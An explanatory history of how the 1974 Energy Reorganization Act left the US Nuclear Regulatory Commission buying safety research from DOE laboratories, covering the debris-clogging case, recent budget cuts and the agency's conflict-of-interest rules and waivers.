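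The conferees also wanted to keep the burden of proof on the companies. The applicant had to supply all the data needed to show that a design was safe, and the regulator needed enough professional competence to see what was missing. The regulator should refuse a licence if the application fell short in any respect it considered significant. This partly answered Hanauer's doubt about demanding research that a licence did not require. But the rule would help only if the regulator was willing to refuse licences, and the AEC had gone on licensing large plants while the evidence on emergency cooling was incomplete.

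The term "confirmatory" suits the Oak Ridge cladding tests, which checked manufacturers' claims. It fits less well with the study of core meltdowns that Shaw's division ignored, because no applicant had claimed that its plant could withstand a meltdown. A strict reading of the conferees' statement could therefore have kept the NRC away from questions that companies had no reason to raise.

The Act restricted the NRC's research less than the statement did. The phrase "confirmatory assessment" appears in the clause about which staff should move. Section 205, which set up the research office, let the NRC carry out or buy whatever research it considered necessary for licensing and related regulation. The limit therefore applied more firmly to the staff the NRC received at the start than to the subjects it could study later.

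The conferees removed other guarantees of expertise too. The Senate had wanted the president to give fair representation to three fields when choosing commissioners, and the Senate committee had hoped for one commissioner from each. The conferees dropped this to give the president more discretion, but insisted that qualifications still mattered. They kept a rule that no more than three of the five commissioners could belong to one party. They also deleted a requirement that the regulator supply technical studies, including new ones where necessary, to citizens' groups and other parties in licensing cases. Under the Senate's version, groups like those in the emergency cooling hearings would have had a right to request these studies.

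### What the sections of the Act provide

In section 2(c) of the Act, Congress found that separating regulation from the AEC's other functions was in the public interest, and that the separation should proceed in an orderly way, "assuring adequacy of technical and other resources necessary for the performance of each". This responded to the fear in 1957 that a separate regulator could not recruit qualified people. The guarantee was weak because Congress did not define "adequacy" or give the NRC a way to enforce it, and the word "each" gave ERDA an equal claim to resources. The Senate committee had read the same promise as requiring a research office with a "full complement" of staff. The conferees kept the promise but let the budget office decide how many staff that meant.

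Section 104(a) abolished the AEC, and Section 104(c) gave ERDA's administrator all the AEC's functions "except as otherwise provided in this Act". Congress therefore had to list only the functions the regulator would get. All others, including any the drafters had overlooked, went by default to ERDA, the promoting agency.

Under section 302, staff, contracts, records, buildings and unspent money went with the function they served. Running the laboratories was not a regulatory function, so ERDA received both the sites and the contracts with the universities and companies that operated them. Congress did not need a clause assigning Oak Ridge or Argonne to ERDA. Section 302 also protected permanent employees for a year from being dismissed or demoted because of the transfer, and section 303 let the budget director settle the remaining details.

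Section 201 established the NRC, and its subsections (f) and (g) listed the exceptions to the AEC's transfer to ERDA. Under 201(f), the NRC received the AEC's licensing and related regulatory functions, along with the officials who carried them out. Under 201(g), it also received the functions of the AEC's licensing boards and the research staff that the budget office allotted to it. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards also moved to the NRC.

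Section 104(h) of the 1974 Act let the NRC and ERDA use any authority the AEC had held for the functions each was taking over. The NRC could therefore issue rules, inspect plants and refuse licences under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 without waiting for a new law. Its authority did not extend to most of ERDA's own nuclear sites. ERDA, the promoting agency, no longer regulated the industry, but the Senate committee made it responsible for the safe operation of its test reactors and other non-commercial facilities, with exceptions in section 202 for certain demonstration reactors and waste stores.

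Section 205 was meant to make up for the missing laboratories. It placed three duties on ERDA and every other federal agency:

- to cooperate with the NRC in deciding which of its research requests should come first;
- to supply the research the NRC asked for, in return for payment of the cost;
- to share information and give NRC staff physical access to facilities, so that they could learn about new technology.

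The House bill already required other agencies to cooperate with the regulator and to supply research for payment. The Senate committee expected cooperation on priorities to include putting the regulator's projects ahead of others where safety justified it. It added a right of physical access because existing law covered information but did not guarantee site visits. Its example was the Fast Flux Test Facility, a reactor under construction in Washington state for testing breeder fuel. The NRC would not license that reactor, but its staff could go there to learn about breeder safety before a company applied to build a breeder.

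The Act gave the NRC a stronger claim on other agencies' help than it gave ERDA. Under section 104(i), ERDA could use the staff and facilities of an agency such as NASA only with that agency's consent, and the work could not detract from the agency's main mission. Section 205 placed no such condition on the NRC's requests. But Congress set no penalty for a late or half-hearted response, and it did not say who would decide if the NRC and ERDA wanted the same test reactor at the same time.

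Congress gave itself some ways to check the result. Section 305 required Congress to consider the growth of the nuclear industry when authorising money for the regulator, a provision aimed at the workload problem of the 1960s. Section 306 ordered the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to report within five years on how well the regulator and its research office were working. That section calls the regulator the "Nuclear Safety and Licensing Commission", a discarded Senate name that the conferees, in their hurry, failed to replace.

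### Counting what moved

According to the White House file, the budget office told Ford that the NRC would have about 1,900 employees and $140 million in fiscal 1975, and that ERDA would have 7,124 employees and $4,193 million. ERDA would have almost four times as many federal employees as the NRC and about 30 times as much money.

Those totals make the split look a little more lopsided than it was, because ERDA also took in people from other agencies. In June, the Senate committee had published estimates of 7,107 federal employees at ERDA and 1,923 at the regulator. Of ERDA's employees, 5,988 would come from the AEC, 1,106 from the Interior Department and 13 from the National Science Foundation. Excluding the staff from Interior and the National Science Foundation, the regulator would have about a quarter of the two agencies' combined workforce.

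The roughly 85,000 people who worked for contractors at AEC sites all went to ERDA's side. If they are included, the regulator had about one person in 48, up from the one in 66 who had worked in regulation before. The share rose because the regulatory staff grew, not because any contractor's laboratory was transferred to the regulator. Both ratios overstate the gap in useful knowledge.

ERDA closely resembled the AEC. According to the June estimates, 84 per cent of ERDA's federal employees and 90 per cent of its budget would come from the AEC. The senators worried that such an agency would favour nuclear power over coal, solar and other sources, so they tried to guarantee each non-military branch at least 7 per cent of ERDA's research money. The conferees also removed that guarantee. Argonne and Oak Ridge now had contracts with an agency that had a new name and a broader mission, but most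 of its officials came from the AEC.

The NRC's largest gain was in research money. The committee's table lists an operating budget of $54.4 million for the AEC's regulators in fiscal 1974 and $125.4 million for the NRC in 1975. The 1975 figure includes $53 million for safety research, which the 1974 figure excludes because the AEC's developers controlled that money. About three-quarters of the apparent growth was therefore research money transferred from the developers to the regulators. The committee estimated that creating both agencies would add only about $4 million a year to federal spending, mostly for the regulator's technical capability.

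Few people came with the research money, and none were laboratory scientists; the Senate committee stated explicitly that all 54 were managers. Such managers choose the questions, arrange the contracts, follow the work and judge the results. Contractors' employees built the equipment and ran the tests. If all 54 moved, each would be responsible for roughly $1 million of other people's research a year.

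Even so, the transfer let the NRC choose and pay for its own experiments from January 1975, without having to persuade the developers first. The NRC also had people who knew the laboratories and could judge their results, most of them specialists in the light-water reactors that utilities were ordering. But with a few dozen managers and no test site, it could not carry out a large test itself, and the "in-house research capability" the Senate committee had spoken of would be mostly analysis and calculation.

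### The arguments over a regulator's laboratory

No version of the bill gave the regulator a reactor-testing site. Even the Senate committee, which complained most about the regulators' dependence, assigned all the AEC's research facilities to ERDA because, it said, the development side had long experience of running these expensive installations.

The AEC's laboratories were also hard to divide. In its 1973 report on the bill, the House committee argued that the same scientists, computers and equipment served both weapons and civilian research, and that a hasty separation would damage both. The committee was opposing a proposal to move the weapons work to the Defense Department. Congress then told ERDA to study that proposal for a year. The same reasoning applied to safety research. A laboratory such as Oak Ridge could study fuel cladding for regulators because it already employed metallurgists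 and chemists for other purposes. Moving a few of these specialists to a regulator would have separated them from the colleagues and equipment they needed, while moving the whole laboratory would have made the regulator responsible for developing reactors again.

There was a stronger case for giving the regulator something smaller. The Senate committee singled out two test reactors in Idaho, LOFT and the Power Burst Facility. LOFT was a small reactor built to undergo a loss of coolant, and the Power Burst Facility also tested for weaknesses in light-water reactors. The committee observed that ERDA would have little use for either, because its development work was mainly on breeders and gas-cooled reactors, for which it had other test facilities. The regulator was the main customer for both reactors, so transferring them would have done little harm to the energy programme.

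The conferees' warning about conflicts of interest is a persuasive argument against a regulator that designs reactors or produces data manufacturers will rely on, but it does not rule out NRC ownership of LOFT. LOFT was there to check other people's designs and calculations. An agency that owned it would have had some interest in defending its own test results, but so does any agency that pays for tests. The conferees nevertheless treated both kinds of work alike, and said that they did not intend the NRC to "build its own laboratories" or duplicate ERDA's research.

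The stronger objections to NRC ownership of LOFT are cost and staffing. LOFT stood on a large government site, and the contractor that ran it also did other work there. The NRC would have needed its own operators or an agreement to share ERDA's. It would also have had to keep them busy after the planned tests ended, which could have tied a small regulator's research budget to one machine. Ownership would have protected the NRC from a developer who wanted to delay LOFT, but it would also have made the NRC responsible for LOFT's delays.

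The Senate committee wanted the regulator to have the use of two reactors, LOFT and the Power Burst Facility, without the burden of owning them. It wrote that ERDA should operate them "primarily" for research managed by the regulator and had a special obligation to make them available. The Act named neither reactor, so the NRC's claim to them rested on the general duties in section 205 and on whatever terms it could agree with ERDA.

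## How the new regulator bought research from the laboratories

The NRC opened in January 1975 with money for safety experiments but no reactor-testing site. It bought the work through reimbursable agreements, under which one agency does a job for another and recovers its costs. In 1978 the NRC and DOE, ERDA's successor, signed a memorandum of understanding about NRC-funded research at DOE's laboratories. They revised it in 1998, and that version still applied when the NRC rewrote its internal rules for placing work at the laboratories (NRC, 2017).

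### From a question to a published report

Research often begins with a request from an office that licenses or inspects plants. For example, engineers in the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, which oversees operating power plants, might ask the research office to find out whether a certain kind of pipe cracks faster than plant owners expect. The research office can also propose studies itself, and the licensing offices can hire a laboratory directly.

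An NRC employee called the contracting officer's representative then writes a statement of work listing the tasks and the reports the laboratory must deliver. The representative, who needs expertise in the subject and training in contracts, also estimates the cost independently so that the NRC can judge the laboratory's price. A contracting officer, who has the legal authority to commit the agency's money, asks the laboratory for a proposal and negotiates the terms. The order goes through DOE because DOE holds the contract with the company or university that runs the laboratory.

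Once work starts, the laboratory sends progress reports. The representative can give the researchers technical direction, but only the contracting officer can approve a change to the cost, schedule or overall scope. The contracting officer can also stop the work or end the agreement. DOE collects its payment through an electronic Treasury system. NRC staff check the bill afterward, and the NRC takes the money back if they find a mistake.

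| | What the NRC controls | What others control |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The statement of work and any change to it | The laboratory proposes how to do the work |
| Staff | Whether to accept the proposal | The laboratory assigns its own employees and can hire subcontractors |
| Schedule | Deadlines, and orders to stop or end the work | DOE runs the facilities and has its own projects for them |
| Data | The results it requires in the statement of work | The laboratory runs the tests, and plant owners hold much of the design data |
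| Publication | The numbering, printing and distribution of reports | The researchers write the report under their own names |

The NRC therefore has more control over the research question and the report than over the people and equipment. It contributes to each laboratory's annual performance evaluation, but DOE decides whether the contractor keeps running the laboratory. The NRC also states in its publications that the views in contractors' reports are not necessarily its own, so the researchers are responsible for their findings and the NRC for how it acts on them.

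NRC staff must also justify choosing a laboratory over a private company. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC’s Management of Agreements with Department of Energy Laboratories* (2010) lists five acceptable grounds: a unique combination of skills, special facilities, the use of patents or proprietary information, knowledge from earlier work, and urgency. Of the 38 justifications examined in the audit, 20 did not show convincingly why a laboratory was the better choice, and 32 gave no sign that anyone had considered a company. Allowing knowledge from earlier work as a ground tends to favor laboratories that already have contracts, since each contract gives them more of that knowledge.

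The auditors also found that the NRC had never received the results of audits of the laboratories, so it could not be sure it was paying the right amounts. The NRC Office of the Inspector General recommended market research before each choice and a review by contract staff outside the office that wanted the work, and the 2017 rules require both.

### Debris in the emergency pumps

The question of whether debris could block a reactor's emergency cooling shows the whole process. After a pipe breaks in a pressurised-water reactor, emergency pumps first inject water from a storage tank. When the tank runs low, they draw spilled water from the sump, a pit at the bottom of the containment building, and send it back through the core. A screen keeps debris out of the pumps, but the jet from the broken pipe would tear insulation off nearby equipment, and the water would carry some of it to the screen.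 A thick enough layer could keep the pumps from getting enough water, so emergency cooling might work at first and fail later.

*Issue 191*, the NRC's history of the case, recounts that the agency declared sump blockage an unresolved safety issue in 1979 and closed it in 1985 with revised guidance. Later research on boiling-water reactors, the other common American type, revealed ways for screens to clog that the NRC had not considered in 1985. Experience at operating plants also showed that paint inside containment could fail and add to the debris. The Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation asked for a larger research effort on pressurised-water plants, and the problem became Generic Safety Issue 191, "generic" because it might affect many plants.

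The NRC's research office hired Los Alamos. *GSI-191 Technical Assessment* (Rao, Letellier and colleagues, 2002) was the main study. Four of its five authors worked at the laboratory and the fifth at a subcontractor, ARES Corporation, while M. L. Marshall managed the project for the NRC. The team had to find out whether debris blocking the screen was a plausible concern for American plants in general. They lacked detailed data on individual plants, so they calculated results for 69 cases that resembled the operating plants without matching them exactly. They considered how much debris a pipe break would create, how much would reach the screen and how far the layer would reduce the flow. Los Alamos proposed computer simulations of the flow to predict how debris would move through the pool of spilled water. A companion report, *GSI-191*, covers experiments with debris in water on model containment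 floors.

Rao and colleagues found a range of conditions in which the pumps could fail, and signs that such conditions existed at several plants, but they could not say which plants would fail. NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, concluded from the same work that less than 10 per cent of the fibrous debris from a small break would clog the screens at 19 reactors. NIRS was treating the modelled cases as real plants, which the data did not justify.

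NRC staff then judged blockage a credible concern and concluded that every pressurised-water plant needed its own evaluation. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards agreed in September 2001 and urged the staff to resolve the matter "expeditiously". On 28 September the research office passed the issue back to the licensing office. The NRC published the Los Alamos report in August 2002.

In 2003 the NRC told plant owners to confirm that they met the cooling rules or describe temporary precautions. In September 2004 it sent them Generic Letter 2004-02, which required each owner to explain within 90 days how and when it would evaluate its sump. Owners committed to modifying the screens at every plant except three, where they had done so within the previous five years. The letter also dealt with the main weakness of the Los Alamos study, because the NRC could require utilities to hand over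 their plant data and the laboratory could not.

The issue took another 15 years to close. Joint tests by the NRC and the industry in 2004 and 2005 showed that chemicals in the water could form solids and make a blockage worse. In March 2010 NRC staff rejected manufacturers' tests that some owners were using to assume less debris, and the industry had to run new ones. The staff also refused to close the issue on the industry's argument that operators would probably notice a leak before a large pipe broke. In 2012 the commissioners approved several ways for owners to comply, the simplest of which was to show that less than 15 grams of fibre per fuel assembly could reach the core. The affected owners installed larger strainers, and the NRC closed the issue in July 2019, nearly 18 years after the research office had handed it over. The laboratory's work therefore accounted for little of the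 delay.

DOE had only an indirect stake in the result. It promoted nuclear power, and the finding meant expense for plant owners across the country, but DOE did not own the plants, and none of its own reactor projects obviously depended on their sump screens. Shaw's division, by contrast, had cut light-water safety research to protect its breeder. Los Alamos had a small incentive to find a problem, since it stood to get more work if the problem proved real. The study is evidence that a laboratory owned by the promoting agency could report findings unwelcome to the industry, but it is a weak test of independence because DOE had little to lose.

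Los Alamos later also worked on the problem for the industry. The South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant, led an effort to resolve it by calculating the risk. The Nuclear Plant Journal (2018) reports that Los Alamos developed a method for estimating how emergency cooling would perform with fibre in the water, and that a private company refined it. The journal lists the laboratory among the project's participants and several utilities among its funders. NRC staff, who eventually approved the South Texas approach, were judging work that came partly from their own former supplier, which is the kind of situation the NRC's conflict-of-interest rules are meant to address.

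### What the NRC kept in-house

The NRC could reject the manufacturers' tests in 2010 because its engineers could see what was wrong with them. A regulator like this is an informed buyer, which pays others for research but has staff who can frame the question, spot a weak method and decide what the result means for a licence. Without such staff, it would have to take the laboratory's or the industry's conclusions on trust.

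The NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Research* describes the agency's research office before its 2026 reorganisation. The office had divisions for engineering, systems analysis and risk analysis, with specialists in fields such as metallurgy, seismology and reactor physics. They studied accidents and near misses, drafted guidance, ran safety calculations and advised the licensing offices. They turned to DOE, universities, companies and foreign partners for other technical work. The NRC did not have a test reactor or the large experimental teams needed to run one.

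The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards also checks the quality of the research. In March 2025 it sent the NRC's chairman a review of the safety research programme, and the NRC staff replied, thanking the committee for examining 11 projects in depth.

The NRC does some of the work on its accident codes in-house and buys the rest. One of the most important codes is MELCOR, which Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico develops for the NRC. It simulates a severe accident from the loss of cooling through the melting of the core to the escape of radioactive material. An NRC analyst can run MELCOR without Sandia's help by changing the description of the plant or the accident, without changing the program. For example, the analyst can see what happens if a plant loses power and its pumps stop an hour later.

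Changing how MELCOR represents molten fuel is much harder. For that the NRC relies mainly on Sandia's developers, who know why the equations take the form they do and which experiments support them. The NRC pays for the work and can decide which improvements matter most. Analysts in other countries also use the code through the NRC's cooperative programme on severe accidents, and they can find errors in it. The NRC can therefore check an applicant's calculations with a tool that the applicant does not control. But if Sandia's team broke up, the NRC could still run the existing version yet struggle to adapt it to a new kind of reactor.

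In the pump-blockage case, the NRC also had to judge a code it had not commissioned, CASA Grande, which the South Texas team wrote to simulate pipe breaks and the spread of debris. NRC staff needed to understand the physics well enough to decide whether to accept the results.

### The case for buying, and its risks

Buying research from the laboratories lets a regulator use equipment and specialists whose cost DOE spreads over many projects. Pump blockage alone required several kinds of expertise. The NRC's list of contracted reports on it includes work on corrosion, debris in water, chemical reactions and its effect on the frequency of core damage.

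Contractor-run laboratories also still have the recruiting advantage that the AEC saw in them, partly because they are exempt from many federal restrictions on pay and hiring (Congressional Research Service, 2026). That advantage is greatest in recruiting scarce specialists whom a regulator needs only occasionally.

A laboratory's breadth of expertise is a weaker reason to hire it when it has to buy some of that expertise from others. Los Alamos used subcontractors from at least three companies for *Knowledge Base for the Effect of Debris on Pressurized Water Reactor* (Rao, Shaffer and colleagues, 2003), a later survey of what researchers knew about debris. The NRC could in principle have hired those companies itself. Los Alamos may well have earned its fee by coordinating them, but the inspector general's auditors had good reason to ask whether NRC staff had looked at the alternatives.

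The most serious risk is that the NRC depends on decisions DOE makes for its own reasons. Under section 205, DOE must supply research on request, but it does not have to keep a test facility open or a group of specialists together in case the NRC needs them in ten years. The NRC can reduce this risk by paying for steady work, as it does with MELCOR, but that makes it more dependent on a single supplier.

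A regulator can also let its own expertise decline because it seems able to buy more at any time. Contract money is easier to cut and restore than a staff of experienced engineers. If those engineers leave, the agency may still get excellent reports from the laboratories, but it will be worse at choosing the questions and at noticing when an answer does not fit the plant it is reviewing.

### Research money and the 2026 reorganisation

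Both funding and staff are shrinking. The totals below are calculated from the NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027* and leave out research on fuel facilities.

| NRC research | Fiscal 2025, enacted | Fiscal 2026, enacted | Fiscal 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating reactors | $37.6 million | $42.6 million | $36.0 million |
| New reactors | $22.9 million | $19.1 million | $14.7 million |
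| Spent fuel, materials and decommissioning | $3.6 million | $4.4 million | $4.0 million |
| Total | $64.1 million | $66.1 million | $54.7 million |
| Full-time posts | 191 | 163 | 141 |

The NRC's 2027 budget request would cut research by 17 per cent in a year, about twice the cut to the agency as a whole. The amount requested for research is close to the $53 million for safety research in the NRC's first budget, when a dollar bought several times as much. By 2001, research money had been falling for over a decade, as Richard Meserve, then the NRC's chairman, said at a briefing recorded in the NRC's *Official Transcript of Proceedings*.

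The NRC says it is cutting research on new reactors because its commissioners wanted a narrower programme and because it needs to move resources into licensing. The development of computer models is among the projects losing money. The NRC expects seven construction-permit reviews for advanced reactors in 2027, so it is reducing work on its analytical tools while the number of unfamiliar designs it must analyse is growing. Some of that work may be finished, since the agency has been preparing for these designs for years, but its budget request does not show that the tools are ready.

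These figures combine salaries, contracts and travel, so they do not show how much goes to DOE's laboratories. In the 2027 request, support staff and supervisors in the operating-reactor budget cost about $239,000 per post. At that rate, the 141 research posts would cost about $34 million, leaving about $21 million for all research contracts, including those with universities and companies. That is a rough upper limit on the laboratories' share. The same calculation for 2026 gives about $28 million.

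The laboratories do some of the NRC's everyday work as well as its research. In July 2009 the NRC had 186 active agreements with them, worth $365 million over their full terms, mostly one to five years. The research office held 119 of the agreements but only 41 per cent of the value. The office that licensed new reactors held 11, which together were worth almost as much as the research office's. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had also been helping with environmental reviews for licence renewals since 1997.

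The NRC reorganised most of its offices in 2026 to carry out an executive order on faster licensing. The research office survived because Congress had created it by statute, and the commission still appoints its director. But *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission's Strategic Direction* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that the NRC now classes the research office as a support office, plans to have its research "right-sized" and wants to draw on related work by DOE's laboratories. The office also gained responsibility for technical training.

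Congress required the regulator to have a research office, but Section 205, as it now stands in the U.S. Code's *Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research*, sets no minimum for the office's spending or staff. The section does require a long-term plan for projects to develop new or improved safety systems, which goes well beyond checking applicants' claims.

Using DOE's existing research could save the NRC money, and for basic data on materials it may make little difference who ordered the tests. But NRC staff write the statement of work for studies the agency buys, while DOE chooses the questions for the studies it commissions, probably to help develop a reactor. If the NRC relies on DOE's studies, it may find that nobody has tested the failure it is worried about.

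As part of the reorganisation, the NRC also planned to dissolve the Office of Administration, which had issued the 2017 rules and employed the contracting officials. In April 2026, it had not decided where acquisitions would go, according to its *Changes Ahead*. In a letter of 18 September to the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) referred to the reorganisation as complete and questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated the combined effects of its reforms on safety and independent oversight.

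## Conflicts of interest at the laboratories, and the NRC's own research centre

DOE had little to gain or lose from the Los Alamos study of clogged pump screens, but it has much more at stake when it needs an NRC licence for its own project. The largest such project was DOE's planned underground repository for nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain, Nevada. DOE's laboratories supplied much of the science behind the plan. If the NRC had hired the same laboratories to check that science, DOE's contractors would have been reviewing its licence application.

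A laboratory's other customers can also give it a conflict of interest. In *Organizational Conflict of Interest Regarding Department of Energy Laboratories* (1999), William Travers, the NRC's executive director for operations and most senior manager, warned the agency's commissioners that the laboratories were expanding into commercial markets, which could limit the NRC's use of them. For example, a laboratory that helps utilities maintain their plants would have a reason to please those clients if the NRC then asked it to inspect the maintenance.

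### How the NRC looks for a conflict

Congress addressed the problem in section 170A of the Atomic Energy Act, which gave the NRC until March 1979 to publish rules. Under the section, which FindLaw reproduces, anyone who wants to do research, evaluation or technical support for the NRC must first disclose whatever might bias the work or give the contractor an unfair advantage over competitors. The NRC can normally sign the contract if it finds that a conflict is unlikely or that conditions in the contract have avoided it. If conditions cannot avoid the conflict, the NRC can still sign if it decides that the contract is in the country's best interests and adds terms to limit the harm.

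The NRC applies the section through two sets of rules. *Contractor Qualifications* (1999), part of the NRC's acquisition regulation, covers private contractors and leaves agreements with other government agencies to separate procedures. The procedures for the laboratories are in Management Directive 11.7 (2017), which also governs ordinary purchases of research. Both require NRC staff to consider whether a contractor has conflicting roles that might bias its judgment.

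The directive describes three ways this can happen. A laboratory that helps write the specification for a later contract could favor its own strengths. It could also learn things on an NRC project that give it an advantage over other bidders. The third problem, which the NRC calls "impaired objectivity" and considers the hardest to fix, arises when a laboratory must judge something it has an interest in. In one of the directive's examples, the NRC asks a laboratory to review an accident code that the laboratory wrote. In another, a laboratory studies the danger of sodium fires in breeder reactors while working on design changes meant to prevent them.

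Conflicts of interest at laboratories are harder to spot than those at companies, because companies bidding for a contract have a reason to point out each other's conflicts. The NRC usually deals with one laboratory at a time, so it depends heavily on what that laboratory discloses. The laboratory must list similar work it has done for DOE or anyone else, usually over the past five years, and any it plans to do. NRC staff are supposed to check the list against the laboratory's website, published studies and what they hear at professional meetings.

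These rules are relevant to the Los Alamos researchers who studied pump blockage for the NRC and later worked on it for the South Texas plant. They mainly address bias in work done for the NRC, so they would not necessarily stop a laboratory from taking an industrial client after its NRC project ended. But if the NRC had then wanted Los Alamos to review the South Texas method, the laboratory would have had to disclose that it had helped develop the method.

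### Avoid the conflict, find someone else, or waive the rule

When NRC staff find a conflict, they first try to remove it. The NRC can ask a laboratory to give up the other work or move it elsewhere, or it can send its own project to a different DOE laboratory. If the conflict is serious, the NRC can stop work in the meantime. These measures are most useful when the conflict comes from a commercial client. When DOE is the applicant, moving a project from Oak Ridge to Argonne helps much less, because both laboratories depend on DOE for their contracts.

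If the conflict remains, staff look for another contractor. According to Travers, if every capable alternative also has a conflict, the contracting officer considers whether the NRC could avoid any of those conflicts. Staff consider a waiver only after that. A waiver can cover one project or a class of work, and it can go to the laboratory or to a company. As a last resort, the NRC can ask Congress to change the law.

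For private contractors, the NRC's *Waiver* sets three conditions:

- the work must be vital to the NRC's programme;
- nobody without a conflict can do it satisfactorily;
- the NRC must have a way to neutralise the conflict, through the contract or through technical review.

Two of the regulation's worked examples show how much the NRC's decision depends on whether another qualified company is available. In the first, a company bids to analyse a reactor component for the NRC while doing similar analyses for the manufacturer. It would normally lose the contract because other well-qualified companies could do the work. In the second, a company that writes respiratory-protection programmes for nuclear plants bids to help revise the NRC's guidance on the same subject. It might get a waiver because it is the only technically acceptable bidder, although its interest in the outcome is not obviously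 smaller than the first company's.

### The 1998 search for alternatives

How often the NRC would need waivers therefore depended on how many other qualified contractors existed. The NRC tried to find out in 1998, during a pilot programme that might have led it to regulate many DOE sites, which would have multiplied the conflicts at the laboratories. The results are in Travers' 1999 paper, SECY-99-043.

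The NRC formed assessment teams, each with a technical expert from the office concerned, a contracts specialist and a lawyer. They reviewed past, current and planned projects at the laboratories and identified 28 technical areas in which conflicts could arise, assuming that the NRC would license DOE's facilities in all of them. In August and September they advertised the list in *Commerce Business Daily*, a government publication for contract notices, and emailed university nuclear departments. Seventy-two companies and universities responded with 215 statements describing what they could do. The teams judged each statement for technical ability and possible conflicts, and finished in December.

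They found alternatives to the laboratories in 24 areas and none in the other four, which were digital controls, fire protection, radiation damage and fuel behaviour. In 23 of the 24 areas, at least some of the companies and universities had potential conflicts of their own, and in seven, every viable source did. The table gives the results for ten of the 28 areas, including the four without an alternative.

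| Technical area | Respondents reviewed | Viable alternatives | Viable alternatives with a possible conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital controls | 2 | 0 | – |
| Fire protection | 7 | 0 | – |
| Radiation damage | 5 | 0 | – |
| Fuel behaviour | 5 | 0 | – |
| Steam generator integrity | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Mechanical engineering | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Electrical engineering | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Severe accident codes | 6 | 2 | 1 |
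| Human performance | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| Guidance on risk analysis | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Alternatives were scarcer than the figure of 24 out of 28 areas suggests. The research office assessed 17 of the areas and found no viable source in four, only one or two in eight, and four or five in the remaining five. The staff also treated conflicts inconsistently. They ruled out one company that was technically qualified to study fuel behaviour because it did similar work for plant owners, but in steam generator integrity they counted a company as viable despite a possible conflict from past work for the industry. In 11 of the 28 areas, the NRC had no alternative that was both capable and free of any apparent conflict.

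A lack of laboratory equipment explains some of the gaps. None of the five respondents on radiation damage had facilities for testing irradiated materials. Two companies could study most aspects of how metal cracks in reactor conditions, but neither could test highly irradiated samples. Companies could hire engineers with reactor experience, but equipment for handling intensely radioactive metal was much harder to get.

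The study is weaker evidence on whether the companies could have replaced the laboratories, because it relied on the companies' own descriptions of themselves. The NRC did not give them trial projects or ask for competing bids, so it did not learn how good their work would be or what it would cost. In some areas, many of the firms had fewer than 100 employees. A small firm might take on one project but not several at once, and the staff worried that NRC offices would compete for the same people.

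The study also cannot establish that no alternative existed in the other four areas, because the teams assessed only the companies that replied. Only two replied about digital controls. In radiation safety, five firms appeared able to evaluate a site's safety but none appeared able to inspect it, although both jobs require the same expertise. The staff called this result "puzzling" and suspected that the firms had overlooked part of the notice or were not interested in inspections. They planned more market research before concluding that the NRC had no alternative.

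The choice of areas also affected the score. In an earlier paper, the staff had said that qualified contractors without a conflict would be very hard to find in uranium enrichment, threat assessment and nuclear material accounting. They left all three out of the 1998 search because they had since decided that regulating DOE was unlikely to create a conflict there. That was reasonable for the question they were asking, but the search therefore left out some of the fields where the NRC was most dependent.

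Travers concluded that the NRC could manage with its existing procedures, though it might need far more waivers than before. All five commissioners agreed, according to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1999), but three were uneasy about the waivers. Commissioner Dicus feared that frequent waivers would damage the policy's credibility and suggest that DOE was held to a lower standard. She wanted the staff to propose a change in the law if the number rose noticeably, and Commissioners Diaz and Merrifield supported her. A more flexible law would have spared the NRC the embarrassment of repeated exceptions, but it would not have removed the laboratories' conflicts.

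### A looser law for DOE's laboratories

Since Congress changed the law in 2005, section 170A has let the NRC hire DOE or a laboratory contractor even when it cannot mitigate a conflict of interest, provided it finds "adequate justification". The Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, in *Nuclear Fees Reauthorization Act of 2005* (2005), said that the provision was meant for "extraordinary circumstances" in which the expertise did not exist elsewhere, but Congress did not put that limit into section 170A.

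DOE's laboratories therefore have an advantage over private companies. A company with an unavoidable conflict can get a waiver only if the NRC can neutralise the conflict, while the law allows a laboratory to do the work even if the conflict is not mitigated. This is close to the double standard that Dicus worried about. The practical case for it is that a regulator facing an urgent safety question may need the only people who can answer it. But Congress has relaxed the rule for contractors that depend on DOE, the promoting agency.

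The NRC's directive is stricter than the law. It adopts the Senate committee's limit and requires an office that wants a waiver to explain why the work is vital, how the results could be biased and why other sources will not do. The office must also describe how the NRC could offset the conflict, for instance by having an independent party review the results. The executive director for operations decides and must notify the commissioners. If the director refuses, the project cannot start, or the NRC must end the part that creates the conflict. When the director grants a waiver, the justification goes into the NRC's document system, subject to the usual limits on public disclosure. These safeguards are useful, but the NRC wrote them and could relax them without asking Congress.

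### A centre without DOE as a client

Waivers are meant for occasional conflicts, but the waste repository would create one lasting decades, because the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 made DOE responsible for developing the repository and the NRC for licensing it. The NRC therefore decided to set up a research organisation that would not work for DOE.

The NRC chose to set up a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), the same legal category as most of DOE's laboratories, but with itself as sponsor. *Road to NRC's Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses*, an NRC conference paper from 1987, describes the route to a contract as "long and arduous". The agency had to justify the need for a centre, develop selection criteria and choose a contractor. In October 1987 it hired Southwest Research Institute (SwRI), a non-profit research organisation in San Antonio, Texas, to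 run the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses. The same year, Congress told DOE to study only one site, Yucca Mountain.

A later NRC paper, *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's federally funded research and development center*, gives two reasons for the arrangement. The first was to prevent conflicts of interest, so the centre's charter limited it to work on the NRC's high-level waste programme. The second was continuity. The law limited ordinary private contracts to five years, but the NRC expected to be reviewing the repository for decades. Each new contractor would have had to learn the site's geology from scratch, while DOE's scientists kept building on what they knew.

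The centre covered earth science, engineering, information management and law. It advised NRC staff and did confirmatory research. In effect, the NRC now had its own research organisation for one field, after the conferees had refused it one in 1974. The centre largely avoided the conflict of interest the conferees had feared, because DOE was responsible for the repository's design and the evidence for its safety.

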